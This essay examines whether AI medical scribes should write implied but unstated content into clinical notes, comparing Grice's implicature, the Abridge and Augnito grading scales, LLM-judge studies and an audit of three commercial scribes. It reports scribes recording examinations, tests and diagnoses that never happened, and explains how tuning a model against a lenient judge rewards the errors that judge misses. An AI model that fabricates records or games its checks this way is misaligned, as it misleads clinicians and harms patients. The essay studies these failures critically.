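# Should an AI that drafts records write down what was implied but not said?

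## What a record can contain that nobody said

An AI scribe is software that turns a recorded conversation into a draft record for a person to review. Doctors use them for clinical notes, and similar software drafts police reports, minutes, social work notes and summaries of asylum interviews. A record is a document that others later rely on as an account of what happened. The signer is the person who approves the draft and is responsible for it, such as the doctor or the police officer. The subject is the person the record is about, who often neither writes nor approves it.

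People leave a lot out when they talk. A doctor and a patient who have discussed the same illness for years seldom name it, and a doctor who looks into an ear rarely says so. The record still needs to include the illness and the ear examination. The drafting system has to state them without marking them as inferred, state them and mark them, leave them out, or ask. Whoever builds or configures the system therefore has to choose an inference rule, which determines which inferred statements a draft may contain and how the draft must show them.

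### From recording to record

*AI Scribes in Health Care* (Leung, Coristine and Benis, 2025) describes tools that generate notes from a spoken consultation for a practitioner to review, revise and approve. According to NHS England's *Guidance on the use of AI-enabled ambient scribing products* (2026), these products can record speech, transcribe it, summarise the transcript using a template, attach clinical codes, write letters and fill in fields of the health record. They may also draw on earlier health records. The source, meaning everything the system works from, can therefore include more than the conversation.

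The American telehealth company Included Health described its pipeline in *A Custom-Built Ambient Scribe Reduces Cognitive Load and Documentation Burden* (Morse, Gilbert and colleagues, 2025). OpenAI's speech recognition model Whisper transcribes the visit. The language model GPT-4o then writes three parts of the note in parallel: the history of the present illness, past encounters and vital signs, and the assessment and plan. GPT-4o then checks each part using another prompt. The clinician typically has a draft after about 14 seconds, edits it and submits it to the health record. Included Health leaves the examination findings to the clinician, but other products can draft them too, such as the commercial scribe studied in *Clinician Experiences With Ambient Scribe Technology* (Duggan, Gervase and colleagues, 2025), which usually took under a minute.

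Transcription introduces errors before the AI infers anything. Morse and colleagues measured a word error rate of 0.26 for Whisper on recordings of mock consultations, or roughly one wrong, missing or added word for every four spoken. Giving the model 200 medical terms lowered the rate to 0.21. Drafts also contain errors. *From Clinical Encounter to Draft Documentation* (2026), a review of the technology, cites one study that found at least one error in 70% of drafts, and another in which the tools omitted or got wrong an average of 26.3% of the key clinical elements.

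Much of a record's accuracy depends on the person who signs it. NHS England's *Using AI-enabled ambient scribing products in health and care settings* (2026) makes the user accountable for the accuracy of the record and requires them to check every draft. Once the professional has signed off the summary, the organisation can delete the recording and transcript unless it needs them to monitor the tool. Included Health does not keep transcripts. To score the drafts, its team treated the notes that clinicians had submitted as the correct answer, so any wrong inference a clinician overlooked counted as right.

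The note may later be read by the next doctor, an insurer, perhaps a court, and the patient, who under British data protection law can ask for a copy and for the correction of mistakes. If the recording is gone by then, a patient who disputes a sentence has only their memory as evidence against a signed note.

### Five kinds of unsaid content

The scribe company Augnito published a sample consultation with its draft note, so the two can be compared line by line. In the consultation, which appears in *Beyond Literal Summarization* (2026) by Vachhani, Shrisvastava and colleagues, a man sees a doctor about burning pain in his upper stomach.

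The mildest kind of unsaid content is rewording. A patient says he has pain "after I eat", and the draft records it as "postprandial". He says he takes Zestril, a brand name, and the draft lists the generic name, lisinopril. Nobody said either term, but if the translations are right, they add no new information to the record.

A record can go a step further and include what follows logically from what was said. The man stopped smoking about ten years ago, after smoking for about fifteen years, so he is a former smoker who started about twenty-five years ago. The sample note, however, gives him "a 15 pack-year history". A pack-year is one packet of cigarettes a day for a year. Nobody in the conversation mentioned how much he smoked, so the calculation relies on a guess that he smoked about a packet a day.

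Conversational implicature is what a speaker conveys without saying it. The term comes from the philosopher H. P. Grice's *Logic and Conversation* (1975). Grice assumed that people normally cooperate in conversation by contributing what the purpose of the exchange requires at that point. From this he derived several maxims, including two of quantity, which require a contribution to be as informative as the exchange needs and no more. Suppose a doctor asks a patient whether she takes her tablets daily, and she answers "most days." She has not said that she ever misses one, but a plain "yes" would have been more informative, so the doctor concludes that she could not truthfully say it.

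Three of Grice's observations about implicatures matter to anyone recording them. What a speaker says may be true while what she implicates is false. She can cancel the implicature without contradicting herself ("most days, well, every day since March"). And the hearer works it out partly from background knowledge that both parties have and assume each other to have. An AI scribe, which is not one of the parties, has only the part of that background that its developers or the clinic have supplied.

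The maxims of quantity also explain why people leave shared knowledge unsaid. Ferracane, Lipton and Ramprasad (2024), in *Analyzing LLM Behavior in Dialogue Summarization*, used them to account for language models' habit of adding what speakers left out. Given a chat in which Greg and Betsy argue about who will fetch Johnny from kindergarten, GPT-4 wrote of "their son". Neither had called him that, presumably because both knew who he was. The researchers called this circumstantial inference. It made up about 38% of the errors they found in summaries by large language models, compared with 1% for BART, an older and smaller model. They considered some of these inferences reasonable in everyday chat, but added that concluding from talk of blood sugar that a patient has diabetes is more serious than guessing at family ties.

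That diabetes inference rests on background knowledge. Unlike an implicature, it may be something the speaker never meant to convey. In Augnito's sample, the doctor hears about burning pain and six months of daily ibuprofen and orders a test for a bacterium that causes ulcers, but never names a diagnosis. The draft contains "peptic ulcer disease" because a reader with medical training would think of it.

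The last kind is routine acts. The sample note describes the patient as "Alert, in no acute distress", which nobody said. Vachhani and colleagues accept the phrase as a standard summary for a patient who can walk and has normal vital signs, although the conversation contains no vital signs. The doctor very probably did see that the man was alert. But a transcript looks the same whether a doctor did something silently or did not do it, so it cannot show whether a phrase like "heart sounds normal" is based on an actual examination.

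### One consultation, four notes

Suppose a patient comes in for a repeat prescription. The doctor asks how she is getting on with the metformin. She answers that her stomach has settled and that her morning sugars are better than in the spring. The doctor says, "Let me have a look at your feet." For the next forty seconds the microphone picks up little except the sounds of a shoe and a drawer. Then the doctor says, "Good, shoes back on," tells her to stay on the same dose and asks her to have a blood test in three months. Nobody has said "diabetes" or described an examination.

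Under strict fidelity, a draft may contain only what someone said, reworded or condensed:

> Taking metformin. Stomach symptoms have settled. Reports better morning blood sugar than in spring. Doctor asked to look at feet. Continue metformin, same dose. Blood test in three months.

Every statement in it is safe. It also has no diagnosis, and a colleague who opens it next year cannot tell whether anyone examined the feet. With unmarked inference the draft looks much more like a note that a doctor would write:

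> Type 2 diabetes, control improving on metformin. Early gastric side effects have resolved. Examined feet, no concerns. Continue metformin, same dose. HbA1c in three months.

HbA1c is a blood test that reflects average blood sugar over the preceding months. The note contains at least five guesses, some better than others: the diagnosis, the cause of the stomach trouble, the examination, its result and the type of blood test. Doctors mostly prescribe metformin for type 2 diabetes, but also for polycystic ovary syndrome and sometimes for blood sugar that is raised but below the diabetic range. "Good" may report a finding or just end a silence. If the draft had included "pulses present, sensation normal", that would have been fabrication, because nothing in the recording suggests that the doctor tested either.

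Marked inference keeps the better guesses and shows them for what they are:

> The patient's type 2 diabetes is inferred from metformin and blood sugar; nobody stated the diagnosis. The patient's stomach symptoms have settled. The doctor appears to have examined the patient's feet but stated no findings. The plan is to continue metformin at the same dose and do a blood test in three months, but nobody stated which test.

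A hedge such as "probable" would be shorter than the label, but it would mislead readers. In a clinical note, "probable type 2 diabetes" means that the doctor is unsure of the diagnosis, and this doctor is sure. The uncertainty is only about what the doctor left unsaid, and the label has to make that clear.

The remaining rule is to ask the signer:

> Taking metformin. Stomach symptoms have settled. Reports better morning blood sugar than in spring. Continue metformin, same dose. Blood test in three months. Before signing: What condition does she take metformin for? Did you examine her feet, and if so, what did you find? Which blood test do you want?

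The doctor can answer these questions in a few seconds that afternoon but may be unable to a month later. Some systems put such questions in the draft as visible placeholders that the signer must fill in or delete.

Real instructions do not always follow one rule. In the prompt that Morse and colleagues printed, the assessment must "only include diagnoses that were explicitly mentioned during the visit". Yet when a patient comes for a refill or a routine follow-up, it should also indicate which pathology or physiological system is being managed. For the woman on metformin, these instructions conflict, because the first excludes the diagnosis and the second invites the model to infer it. The model can hardly mark the diagnosis as inferred, since the instructions for the history section tell it not to mention gaps or express uncertainty. If it uses the company's set sentence for visits without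 a diagnosis, the note will read "Patient was not provided a diagnosis". That is true of the visit, but any reader will take it to mean that she does not have one.

### How sure is sure enough

Grice described the underlying conflict between his maxims of quantity and his maxim of quality, "Do not say that for which you lack adequate evidence." In his example, someone planning a trip asks where a friend lives and gets the answer "Somewhere in the South of France". The speaker lacks the evidence to be more precise, so the answer gives less information than the listener needs.

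How much evidence is adequate depends on what a mistake costs, and a small calculation makes the dependence visible. The numbers are invented for illustration. Let a true inferred statement be worth B to the people who use the record, let a false one cost H, and let leaving it out count as zero. If the statement is true with probability p, then writing it is worth pB − (1 − p)H on average. That is greater than zero only when

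p > H / (B + H).

With B = 1 and H = 19, the system should write the statement unmarked only if it is more than 95% likely to be true. If marking the statement reduces the harm of an error to 3, because a warned reader checks before acting, the threshold falls to 75%. So if the diabetes inference is 90% likely to be right, the system should include it but mark it.

Kalai and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, propose the same rule for testing language models in general. The test instructions state a confidence threshold t. A correct answer earns one point, "I don't know" earns nothing, and a wrong answer loses t/(1 − t) points. The penalty is 19 points at a threshold of 0.95 and 3 points at 0.75 (the paper prints 2 for 0.75, which does not fit its formula). Kalai and colleagues would ideally base the penalty on real-world harm, but consider that impractical because harm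 varies with the problem, the application and the users. The same difficulty arises within a single note, where a wrong guess about which blood test the doctor wants can be corrected with a phone call, but a wrong diagnosis may stay in the patient's record for years.

Marking may also lower B, because readers skip cluttered notes and soon stop heeding labels that appear on every other line. If marking did not reduce usefulness, there would be no reason to leave an inference unmarked, since a marked one does less harm when wrong and the same good when right. But if a marked true statement is worth 0.9 instead of 1, and the other numbers stay the same, the threshold for writing a marked inference rises to about 0.77, and leaving off the mark is better only when the probability that the inference is correct is above 0.99.

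The signer may know the truth, which the reasoning so far has treated as something the system has to estimate. If we subtract 0.2 for the signer's time and attention, a question that gets the right answer is worth 0.8, however unsure the system was. On these figures, asking is better than a marked guess until the guess is about 97% likely to be right. That threshold depends heavily on the 0.2, which won't hold for every question, because the third question of the day takes little effort to answer and the sixtieth will get a careless answer.

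### Two arguments

An advantage of recording only what people said is that anyone with the transcript can check the draft, and the check can even be automated. *AegisVox* (2026), a system for processing long recordings of speech, fixes a list of single clinical statements drawn from the conversation before the model writes a note. Every item in the note must cite at least one of these statements, with the supporting quotation copied character for character, and the prompt reads in part: "Never infer missing diagnoses, exams, tests, treatments, or recommendations from world knowledge." If a draft contains unmarked inferences, checking it against the transcript no longer separates true sentences from plausible false ones, and a tired signer may well approve both. Clinicians who answered an open-ended survey for *Patient Safety Risks from AI Scribes* (2025) reported scribes that fabricated or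 misrepresented diagnoses and examination findings, though such a survey cannot show how often this happens.

A false inference in a record can also carry over into summaries of it. In *AI in the Clinical Documentation Loop*, Liu, Nguyen and Gurgenci (2026) used the records of 300 hospital admissions. They had a language model rewrite a passage from each in neutral terms, then made a second version that differed only in one added diagnosis, which was worded as an open possibility and appeared nowhere else in the record. A different model summarised both versions. When the added diagnosis was one that often accompanies the patient's main illness, in 24.6% of cases it appeared in the summary of the altered record but not in the other summary. The figure was 16.1% for diagnoses that rarely accompany the illness. Across five other models, the rate for related diagnoses ranged from 5.8% to 31.2%.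 Standard quality scores showed no detectable change.

The planted diagnosis almost always stayed "possible" and became a confirmed one in at most 0.6% of cases, but the hedge did not keep it from spreading. A clinician on the team reviewed 24 pairs of summaries and considered only 14 of the planted diagnoses unsupported. Seven of those 14 had reached the summary, and the clinician rated five of the seven as likely to lead to unnecessary tests or a change in treatment. Because the researchers planted these errors themselves, the experiment measures how far a bad inference spreads once it is in the record, not how often scribes produce one.

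Vachhani and colleagues argue that clinical documentation is interpretation, not transcription, and that penalising models for sound inferences would produce notes that are faithful to the transcript but incomplete and potentially dangerous. They work for a company that would benefit from a lenient standard, but their sample consultation supports the argument regardless. The doctor stops the ibuprofen, orders the test for the ulcer bacterium and starts a drug to protect the stomach lining. A note that listed these steps without a diagnosis would be a poor guide for the next doctor. The patient is also allergic to penicillin, and the usual treatment for the bacterium includes a penicillin. The draft specifies a treatment without penicillin, which nobody had said aloud. It is hard to allow inferences this sound while excluding ones like the pack-years, and graded scales of support are an attempt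 to do so.

Readers also draw conclusions from what a record leaves out. In one of Grice's examples, a reference for a philosophy post praises only the candidate's English and regular attendance, and the reader concludes that he is no good at philosophy. People read records the same way. If a note doesn't mention the feet, they assume nobody looked at the feet. A strictly faithful draft leaves that inference to a later reader, who was not in the room and may have no recording to consult.

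Doctors can close the gap by saying more aloud, and many already do. Clinicians interviewed for *Clinicians’ rationale for editing ambient AI–drafted clinical notes* (2026) described naming the body part when a patient only points, and narrating each step of an examination so the software would record it. One did this during a rectal examination. A physician quoted in *Physician Perspectives on Ambient AI Scribes* (2025) wanted the tool to capture examinations without this narration, which "feels a little bit awkward".

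## Two scales for grading inferred statements in clinical notes

Researchers used to classify errors in machine summaries of conversations largely by grammar, such as a wrong name, a wrong verb or a missing "not". In 2024 Ferracane and colleagues found that these labels were a poor fit for the errors of large language models. They added a category called circumstantial inference for plausible assumptions in which no single word is wrong. Abridge and Augnito, two companies that sell AI scribes, have each published a scale for telling sound assumptions in a clinical note from unsound ones. Two of the three researchers on the 2024 study worked at Abridge, and the company's scale uses their word "circumstantial".

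### A name for plausible guesses

The conversations in the 2024 study came from two public collections. SAMSum contains short chats that linguists made up about everyday topics, and DialogSum contains real spoken dialogues. GPT-4 and a smaller model, Alpaca-13B, summarised them after a one-line instruction. Two paid proofreaders then marked the shortest stretches of each summary that misrepresented the conversation or added information it did not support. They were told not to mark common knowledge or logical inferences. About 23% of GPT-4's summaries still contained at least one marked stretch.

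The proofreaders often disagreed about what to mark. Their agreement was an F1 score of 67%, roughly what two people would get if each marked 100 stretches of text and 67 matched. One of the researchers, a linguist, then sorted the errors by type without a second rater, so nobody measured whether another person would have classified the same errors as circumstantial inference. That category made up 38% of the language models' errors, but its share may be larger partly because other errors became rarer. Logical errors, such as putting events in the wrong order, made up over half of the older models' errors but only 17% of the language models'.

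In the chat about fetching Johnny from kindergarten, Greg greets Betsy with "Hi, honey", which helps explain why GPT-4 took them for a couple with a son. In another chat, Cameron calls Peyton "Honey", and the summary describes Peyton as Cameron's daughter, presumably because Peyton has been asking for a video game. Ferracane and colleagues considered that guess plausible too, and it probably is. But the same endearment is used to support a marriage in one chat and parenthood in the other, and neither transcript contains anything that would show if the guess was wrong.

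Software was poor at finding these errors. Four standard metrics scored between 40% and 50% on the language models' summaries, where guessing would score 50%. The best method, at 70%, gave ChatGPT a separate prompt for each type of error, including a definition of circumstantial inference. ChatGPT then rated from 1 to 5 how well the conversation supported each suspect phrase, and any rating below 5 counted as an error. *DIAL-SUMMER* (2026) tested several newer models as LLM judges, which are language models told to grade another model's output. GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 spotted hallucinations best when the prompt included that study's detailed definitions of error, while Llama 3.1, an older model than those two, did best with a basic prompt.

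### Abridge's levels of support and severity

Abridge's *The Science of Confabulation Elimination* is a white paper that sets out the company's internal guidelines for claims the conversation doesn't support. Reviewers grade every factual claim in a note on one of five levels:

- **Directly supported:** the claim matches the transcript without any meaningful deviation or assumption.
- **Reasonable inference:** nobody stated the claim, but other interpretations are highly unlikely, and most clinicians would feel confident inferring the same from the transcript alone.
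- **Questionable inference:** the claim is plausible, but so are other interpretations, and most clinicians would not feel confident.
- **Unmentioned:** most clinicians would agree that nothing in the transcript indicates the claim.
- **Contradiction:** the claim conflicts with something in the transcript.

A separate scale, used only for claims without direct support, grades how much harm a claim would do if nobody corrected it. An error is major if most clinicians would expect it to damage care, or see a real chance of substantial harm. It is moderate if some effect on care is plausible but substantial harm is unlikely, and minimal if it would make little or no difference. Abridge counts subtle errors, such as a slightly wrong dose, among the worst because a reader will probably miss them.

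The two scales correspond to two quantities in the earlier calculation, the probability that a statement is true and the harm it would do if false. Keeping them separate makes sense. In the white paper's example of a reasonable inference, a draft mentions "diabetes" after a doctor continues metformin and monitors HbA1c. That inference is well supported, but if wrong it would do far more harm than a wrong guess about whether the patient drove to the clinic. However, the white paper doesn't give a rule for combining the two grades or make clear whether the company's software leaves questionable inferences in the note.

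For the woman on metformin whose doctor asked to see her feet, "type 2 diabetes" would probably count as a reasonable inference. "Examined feet, no concerns" is harder to grade, since clinicians could well disagree about whether the doctor's "Good" was a finding. "Pulses present" would be graded as unmentioned.

A claim counts as a reasonable inference if other interpretations are highly unlikely and most clinicians would feel confident in it. A claim can meet one condition and fail the other, because the first concerns the patient and the second concerns clinicians' opinions. "Most" could mean 55% of clinicians, and a reviewer has to guess what colleagues would think. Abridge acknowledges that clinicians may disagree about a particular inference, but it publishes no figure for how often its reviewers agree.

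Clinicians agreed little in two studies of a related task, reviewing errors flagged by automated systems. *When evaluation becomes intervention in clinical AI* (Abou Mrad, Conti and colleagues, 2026) describes an AI system's audit of 124 urology consultations. Three academic urologists used the same guidelines and transcripts to decide which of the system's flags were meaningful, and their agreement was only slight to fair. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (Fox, Markham and colleagues, 2026) cites a study in which ten clinicians decided whether an automated judge's flags were genuine. Their agreement was 0.24 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. This evidence is indirect because neither study asked about grades of inference, but it suggests that a "most clinicians" test needs an actual panel of clinicians, at least for the difficult cases.

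### Detecting and correcting unsupported claims

Abridge uses the scale in its product to check and correct drafts before clinicians see them. A language model writes the first draft. A second model, which the company trained on more than 50,000 examples, grades the support for each claim and explains its grade. When it finds a claim unsupported, another automated system reads the claim and the explanation, then corrects the claim, deletes it or dismisses the flag as a false alarm. In the white paper's example, a patient says he takes Prozac and then corrects himself to Lexapro. The first draft has Prozac, and the system changes it to Lexapro.

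Abridge reports that its detector caught 97% of unsupported claims on an internal benchmark of over 10,000 realistic encounters, while GPT-4o caught 82%. OpenAI has replaced GPT-4o, a 2024 model, several times, so the comparison is weak evidence of how the detector would do against a current general-purpose model. Abridge also wrote the test itself, partly by altering claims so that the transcript no longer supported them. Planted errors can be easier to catch. One judge that Fox and colleagues tested scored the faulty note below its correct version in about 94% of pairs when they had planted the error themselves, but in about 83% on a separate benchmark of errors curated by physicians.

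The white paper gives no false-alarm rate either. Fox and colleagues call a detection figure "uninterpretable" without one. A detector can catch every error by flagging every note. They built a judge on a widely used method for checking that a note covers the facts of a conversation, and at its natural setting it flagged 98.7% of the notes that had nothing missing.

Suppose a set of drafts contains 1,000 claims, 50 of them unsupported. A detector that catches 97% of unsupported claims will find 48 or 49 of them. If it also flags 5% of the 950 sound claims, that adds 47 or 48 false flags, so about half of all its flags are wrong. The correction system can dismiss these, but when it fails to, it changes or deletes a true statement, and the clinician sees no sign of the change in the draft. Reasonable inferences are especially at risk because no sentence in the transcript states them.

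*Mitigating Hallucinations in Medical Question Answering on ESC Cardiology Guidelines* (2026) reports both errors removed and false alarms raised by a system that answers cardiology questions. Its checking and correction steps reduced 284 confirmed hallucinations to 32 final answers with genuine errors, or 1.7% of all answers. But only 45% to 51% of the checker's objections concerned real hallucinations. Checking an answer against a guideline is a different task from checking a note against a conversation, so these rates can't substitute for Abridge's missing rate. They do show that a system can remove most errors even when about half of its objections are false alarms.

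Clinicians who use Abridge can also open Linked Evidence, which shows the evidence behind each AI-generated summary. They can check a reworded statement quickly this way. If the statement is inferred, such as a diagnosis of diabetes, the link can show only the talk of metformin and HbA1c, and the signer still has to judge whether that is enough. The detector has already graded every claim, but the white paper describes no label that tells the signer which statements are inferences. Without one, a clinician has to open the evidence to learn that nobody said "diabetes".

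### Augnito's tiers and two judges

*Beyond Literal Summarization*, an April 2026 paper by Augnito's researchers, sorts claims into tiers and gives each a verdict. The two companies' scales correspond as follows.

| How the claim relates to the conversation | Abridge's level | Augnito's tier and verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Someone said it | Directly supported | 1, supported |
| Someone said it in other words or used another drug name | Directly supported | 2a and 2b, supported |
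| Nobody said it, but the evidence is strong | Reasonable inference | 3, supported |
| Nobody said it, and the evidence is open to doubt | Questionable inference | No tier |
| Nothing indicates it | Unmentioned | 4, hallucinated |
| The conversation contradicts it | Contradiction | 5, hallucinated |

Augnito has no tier for doubtful inferences, which are the difficult cases. A claim with some evidence has to be graded either as clinical reasoning or as having no basis. The paper's example of tier 4 doesn't help because it fits tier 5 better. In it, a patient says there is no family history, and the note records a family history of diabetes.

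Augnito's researchers had a language model write notes from 100 anonymised transcripts in various specialties, then had two LLM judges check every claim. They prompted the literal judge to act as a medical fact checker and mark as hallucinated anything "not directly stated in the conversation". They prompted the second judge to act as an expert in clinical documentation and accept any claim that repeated or paraphrased what someone had said, as well as any "medically reasonable inference that a trained clinician would draw".

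The second judge first looked for each claim in the facts from the whole conversation, including under other names. If it found nothing, it checked whether the claim was a reasonable inference, a standard summary phrase or a more technical term for something said. It called the claim a hallucination only if it was none of these. It could also look up medical terms, diagnoses and drug names in a reference collection. It always had to reject certain claims, including a dose or duration with no equivalent in the conversation and a procedure or test that nobody mentioned.

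The literal judge flagged 35.2% of claims on average, the second judge 9.1% and human annotators 10.4%. *Beyond Literal Summarization* concludes that the literal judge's extra flags came from the evaluation's design, not from real errors.

Much of that is convincing, because a checker that rejects "emesis" when the patient said "vomiting" is useless for clinical notes. Other studies have also found that error rates depend heavily on the checker. Fox and colleagues cite a study from another vendor in which clinicians found errors in 6.2% of AI-written notes and an automated reviewer found them in 24.4% of the same notes.

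The comparison is weaker evidence that notes should contain inferences. The literal judge is stricter than strict fidelity, which allows rewording. For its sample consultation about stomach pain, the paper lists ten claims that the literal judge rejected and the second judge accepted. Five of them are only rewordings, such as "emesis" and the generic name lisinopril, and a judge that allowed rewording but no inference would have accepted them. The paper gives no such breakdown for the other 99 transcripts, so it's unclear how much of the fall from 35.2% to 9.1% came from permitting inference. The second judge also had the reference collection and checked claims against the whole conversation, and the experiment didn't test any of these changes separately.

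### The same average, different claims

A judge and a group of clinicians can flag the same share of claims without flagging the same ones. At Augnito's rates, the annotators would flag 104 of 1,000 claims and the second judge would flag 91. If all of the judge's flags are among the annotators' 104, the two agree on 98.7% of the claims. If none are, they still agree on 80.5% because both pass most claims. In that case, the judge has missed every error the annotators found. The published averages are consistent with either extreme or any overlap in between.

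Abou Mrad and colleagues give a similar example with 100 notes, five of them unsafe. Their hypothetical judge also flags five notes, but all five are safe, so it agrees with the clinicians on 90% of the notes and catches none of the unsafe ones. The researchers also describe a real instance of this problem, in an evaluation of a paediatric decision-support system. LLM judges agreed with physicians when they rated the system's answers on a graded safety scale, but when the judges had to pass or fail each answer, they passed 89% to 100% of those the physicians considered unsafe.

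Comparing verdicts item by item can rule this out. In *Compositional Reasoning Depth Predicts Clinical AI Failure* (2026), three physicians graded 79 answers to questions about health records without seeing the LLM judge's verdicts. The judge agreed with their majority on 96.2% of the answers, or 0.91 out of 1 on a score that corrects for chance agreement. When the judge had to name the type of error, agreement on hallucinations was lower, at 73%. Augnito's researchers had the judges' and annotators' verdicts for the same notes, so they could have published the same comparison. They call the gap of 1.3 percentage points consistent with normal variation between annotators, but give no figure for that variation.

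The sample note raises further doubts about what the second judge lets through. According to the paper, both judges correctly rejected a family history of colorectal cancer and an allergy to sulfonamides. Neither claim appears in the note as printed. The printed note does contain several other things that the transcript doesn't support, besides the invented pack-years:

- It gives the patient's age as 54, which nobody mentioned, though it may have come from his chart.
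- He said the pain "sometimes" wakes him, and the note has it "frequently awakening him".
- The doctor asked to see him in four weeks, and the note adds a reassessment in four to eight.

None of these is in the paper's list of claims, so it is unclear whether either judge caught them.

### What the doctor did and what the doctor thought

The second judge's rules allow "in no acute distress" when vital signs are normal. The judge accepted the phrase in the sample note on the basis of normal vital signs, but the transcript doesn't include any vital signs, so both statements were unsupported.

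Even real vital signs would not have justified the phrase. A normal pulse and blood pressure make it likely that the patient was comfortable, but the phrase appears among the examination findings, where a reader takes it to mean that the doctor looked at the patient and saw no distress. A judge that applied the same reasoning to other routine phrases would accept records of examinations that never took place. Fox and colleagues describe an audit in which two of the three commercial scribes documented physical examinations for telephone consultations. Maxim Topaz, who studies AI and nursing at Columbia University, said in an interview carried by The Hospitalist that scribes tend to fill gaps with "plausible-sounding language".

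Plans raise the same difficulty. *Beyond Literal Summarization* says the literal judge was wrong to flag notes that recorded an order for an HbA1c test for a patient with classic symptoms of diabetes, because guidelines support the test. But guidelines can only show that the doctor should have ordered the test, not that she did. If she forgot, the note records an order that doesn't exist, and the next doctor may assume that a result is on its way. The sample note also recommends considering a referral and an upper endoscopy if the symptoms persist, though the doctor suggested neither. The paper defends the referral as standard care but doesn't discuss the endoscopy, although its rules require the judge to reject any procedure that nobody mentioned.

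The distinction is easier to miss with a diagnosis, because the same words can describe the patient's illness or the doctor's opinion. Under the heading "Assessment", "peptic ulcer disease" means the doctor believes the patient has an ulcer. Medical knowledge can show that an ulcer is likely, but not that the doctor had reached that conclusion, and in the sample consultation she tells the patient, "We'll need to do some tests."

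Fox and colleagues print the prompt for a judge that their company, Composo, uses in its own evaluations, and this judge handles such cases differently. The prompt allows "light synthesis" and standard phrases for normal findings, as long as the doctor has mentioned the finding in some form. It doesn't allow conclusions that give a clinician a meaningfully different understanding of the patient than the transcript supports. In one of its examples, a patient has had chest pain for perhaps a year, and the doctor orders a heart tracing and probably a stress test. The draft includes the diagnosis "stable angina", which the judge must flag because the tests are meant to find out whether the patient has it.

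By that reasoning, "peptic ulcer disease" looks premature too. The two cases differ, though, because Augnito's doctor also stops the ibuprofen and starts a drug to protect the stomach, which suggests that her working assumption is already an ulcer or something like it. "Likely peptic ulcer disease" would fit that better, and the paper's own example of a tier 3 inference has a similar hedge. The sample note has no hedge, but the second judge still accepted the diagnosis.

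A case in *Comparing artificial intelligence- vs clinician-authored summaries* shows how a sensible inference can be wrong. An AI summary of a simulated health record gave "worsening control" as the reason for an increase in a patient's diabetes medication. Most clinicians would probably have guessed the same. But according to the full record, the doctor raised the dose because the patient had tolerated the starting dose of metformin, and nobody had yet repeated the blood test that would show whether control was worsening. This mistake could be found because the true reason was in the record, but a reviewer with the transcript can't find such a mistake when only the doctor knows the reason.

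The "most clinicians" test has the same weakness. Suppose 80% of clinicians would diagnose an ulcer from a given conversation. A scribe that always writes "ulcer" misstates the opinion of one doctor in five, even if every patient has an ulcer. It is most likely to be wrong when a doctor has an unusual reason to disagree, which is when her colleagues most need to read what she thought.

Some doctors have noticed this in practice. *Performance, acceptability, and impact of ambient listening scribe technology* (Memon, Brand and colleagues, 2026) evaluated a scribe in an Australian hospital's outpatient clinics, where 43 of the 100 participating clinicians answered a survey. One wrote that the technology "jumped to conclusions that were not my own", and the evaluation describes the scribe's tendency towards particular diagnoses and their typical features. The doctors also unintentionally left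 some of the evidence unsaid. One said in an interview, "I don't necessarily say everything." Overall the clinicians liked the tool, and 88% of respondents thought it produced good notes.

### What a model would learn from each judge

Augnito's researchers warn that penalising valid inferences leads to incomplete notes. They trained no model, so this is only a prediction, but the mechanism is sound because a model penalised equally for true and invented diagnoses does best by writing neither.

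The same mechanism operates when the judge is lenient. Abou Mrad and colleagues point out that selecting or training a system on a judge's scores favours whatever errors the judge misses. Even without training, a team that tries many prompts and keeps the best-scoring one favours the same errors. A model tuned on the scores of Augnito's second judge could add "in no acute distress" to every note and a guideline test to every plan without being penalised. The average score would stay low while the notes filled up with acts and orders that nobody can confirm.

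Both problems get worse when a judge can only answer "supported" or "hallucinated". *Prompt Architecture as a High-Impact Design Factor in Expert-Rated Clinical Documentation Quality* (Eceizabarrena-Matxinandiarena, Frutos-Reoyo and colleagues, 2026) includes a small audit that allowed a third answer. Every phrase in ten discharge reports was classed as stated in the patient's notes, reasonably deducible by a clinician, or hallucinated, which meant unsupported or plainly wrong. In the eight reports that GPT-5.2 wrote, 22.5% of the phrases were deductions and 4.5% were hallucinations. With only two answers, the hallucination rate would have been 27% under a literal standard and 4.5% under a lenient one. Separate counts let developers see whether a change to the model removed hallucinations or only deductions.

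Humans wrote the other two reports in the audit, and 22.6% of their phrases counted as hallucinations. Two reports are a very small sample, and some of those phrases may have been wrong. But someone who has treated a patient for weeks knows things that aren't in the notes and can truthfully write them down. A reviewer who sees only the notes has to grade such a phrase the same as an invention. That grade is fair for a model that also has only the notes.

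## Three commercial scribes and the acts they recorded that never happened

The error rates that Abridge and Augnito publish come from their own tests. In *One note in three*, Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026) audited three commercial scribes, which they identify only as A, B and C. They finished in August 2026. After discarding most of the suspected errors as defensible, they found at least one error in 31.3% of the notes. Some of the most serious errors were records of examinations, tests and advice that, according to the transcripts, never happened.

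### How the audit counted errors

All three products wrote notes from the same 142 consultations. In 57 of these, British clinicians saw actors playing patients, and another 45 were simulated American consultations. The researchers wrote the other 40 themselves, and in 30 of those they planted details that scribes tend to mishandle. Scribe A worked from transcripts and produced two versions of each note, while Scribes B and C listened to replayed audio, for a total of 565 notes. None of the products had a patient record to consult.

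Claude Opus 5, a language model, then read every note twelve times. In eleven of the passes it searched for one kind of error, such as an omission or a wrong dose, and in the twelfth for anything the others might miss. It proposed 13,678 candidate errors and rated 5,898 important enough to pursue. Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.5 each checked those against the full note and transcript, with instructions to refute a candidate if they could defend doing so. When they disagreed, GPT-5.4 decided. About one in ten of the candidates reviewed survived, leaving 618 from 177 notes. Several passes often caught the same mistake, so Fox and colleagues estimate that the 618 findings represent about 265 distinct errors.

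The reviewing models had to reject a candidate error if the disputed statement was a paraphrase, a normal documentation convention or a "justified clinical inference". A draft that listed diabetes as the diagnosis for a patient on metformin would probably not have been counted as an error. The count therefore leaves out most sound inferences, and the inferences that remain are ones the models did not classify as justified.

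Two clinicians checked small samples without knowing which candidate errors had survived. One, a physician who co-wrote the paper and designed the method, upheld 20 of 21 surviving errors. The other, who had no other role in the study, upheld 12 of 12. The samples also contained 13 candidates that the models had rated as highly important and then rejected, and the clinicians judged all 13 to be genuine errors. In total, they turned down one of the 46 items. Few of the 618 findings are therefore likely to be false alarms, unless clinicians tend to agree with whatever they are shown, which this sample can't rule out. If the clinicians were right about the rejected candidates, the audit undercounts errors.

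The 31.3% also depends on the mix of consultations. Errors appeared in 43.4% of the notes on the British recordings and 13.5% of the notes on the ten scripts whose writer knew nothing of the planted details. Since no doctor wrote notes on the same consultations, the audit can't show whether the scribes do better or worse than the people they assist.

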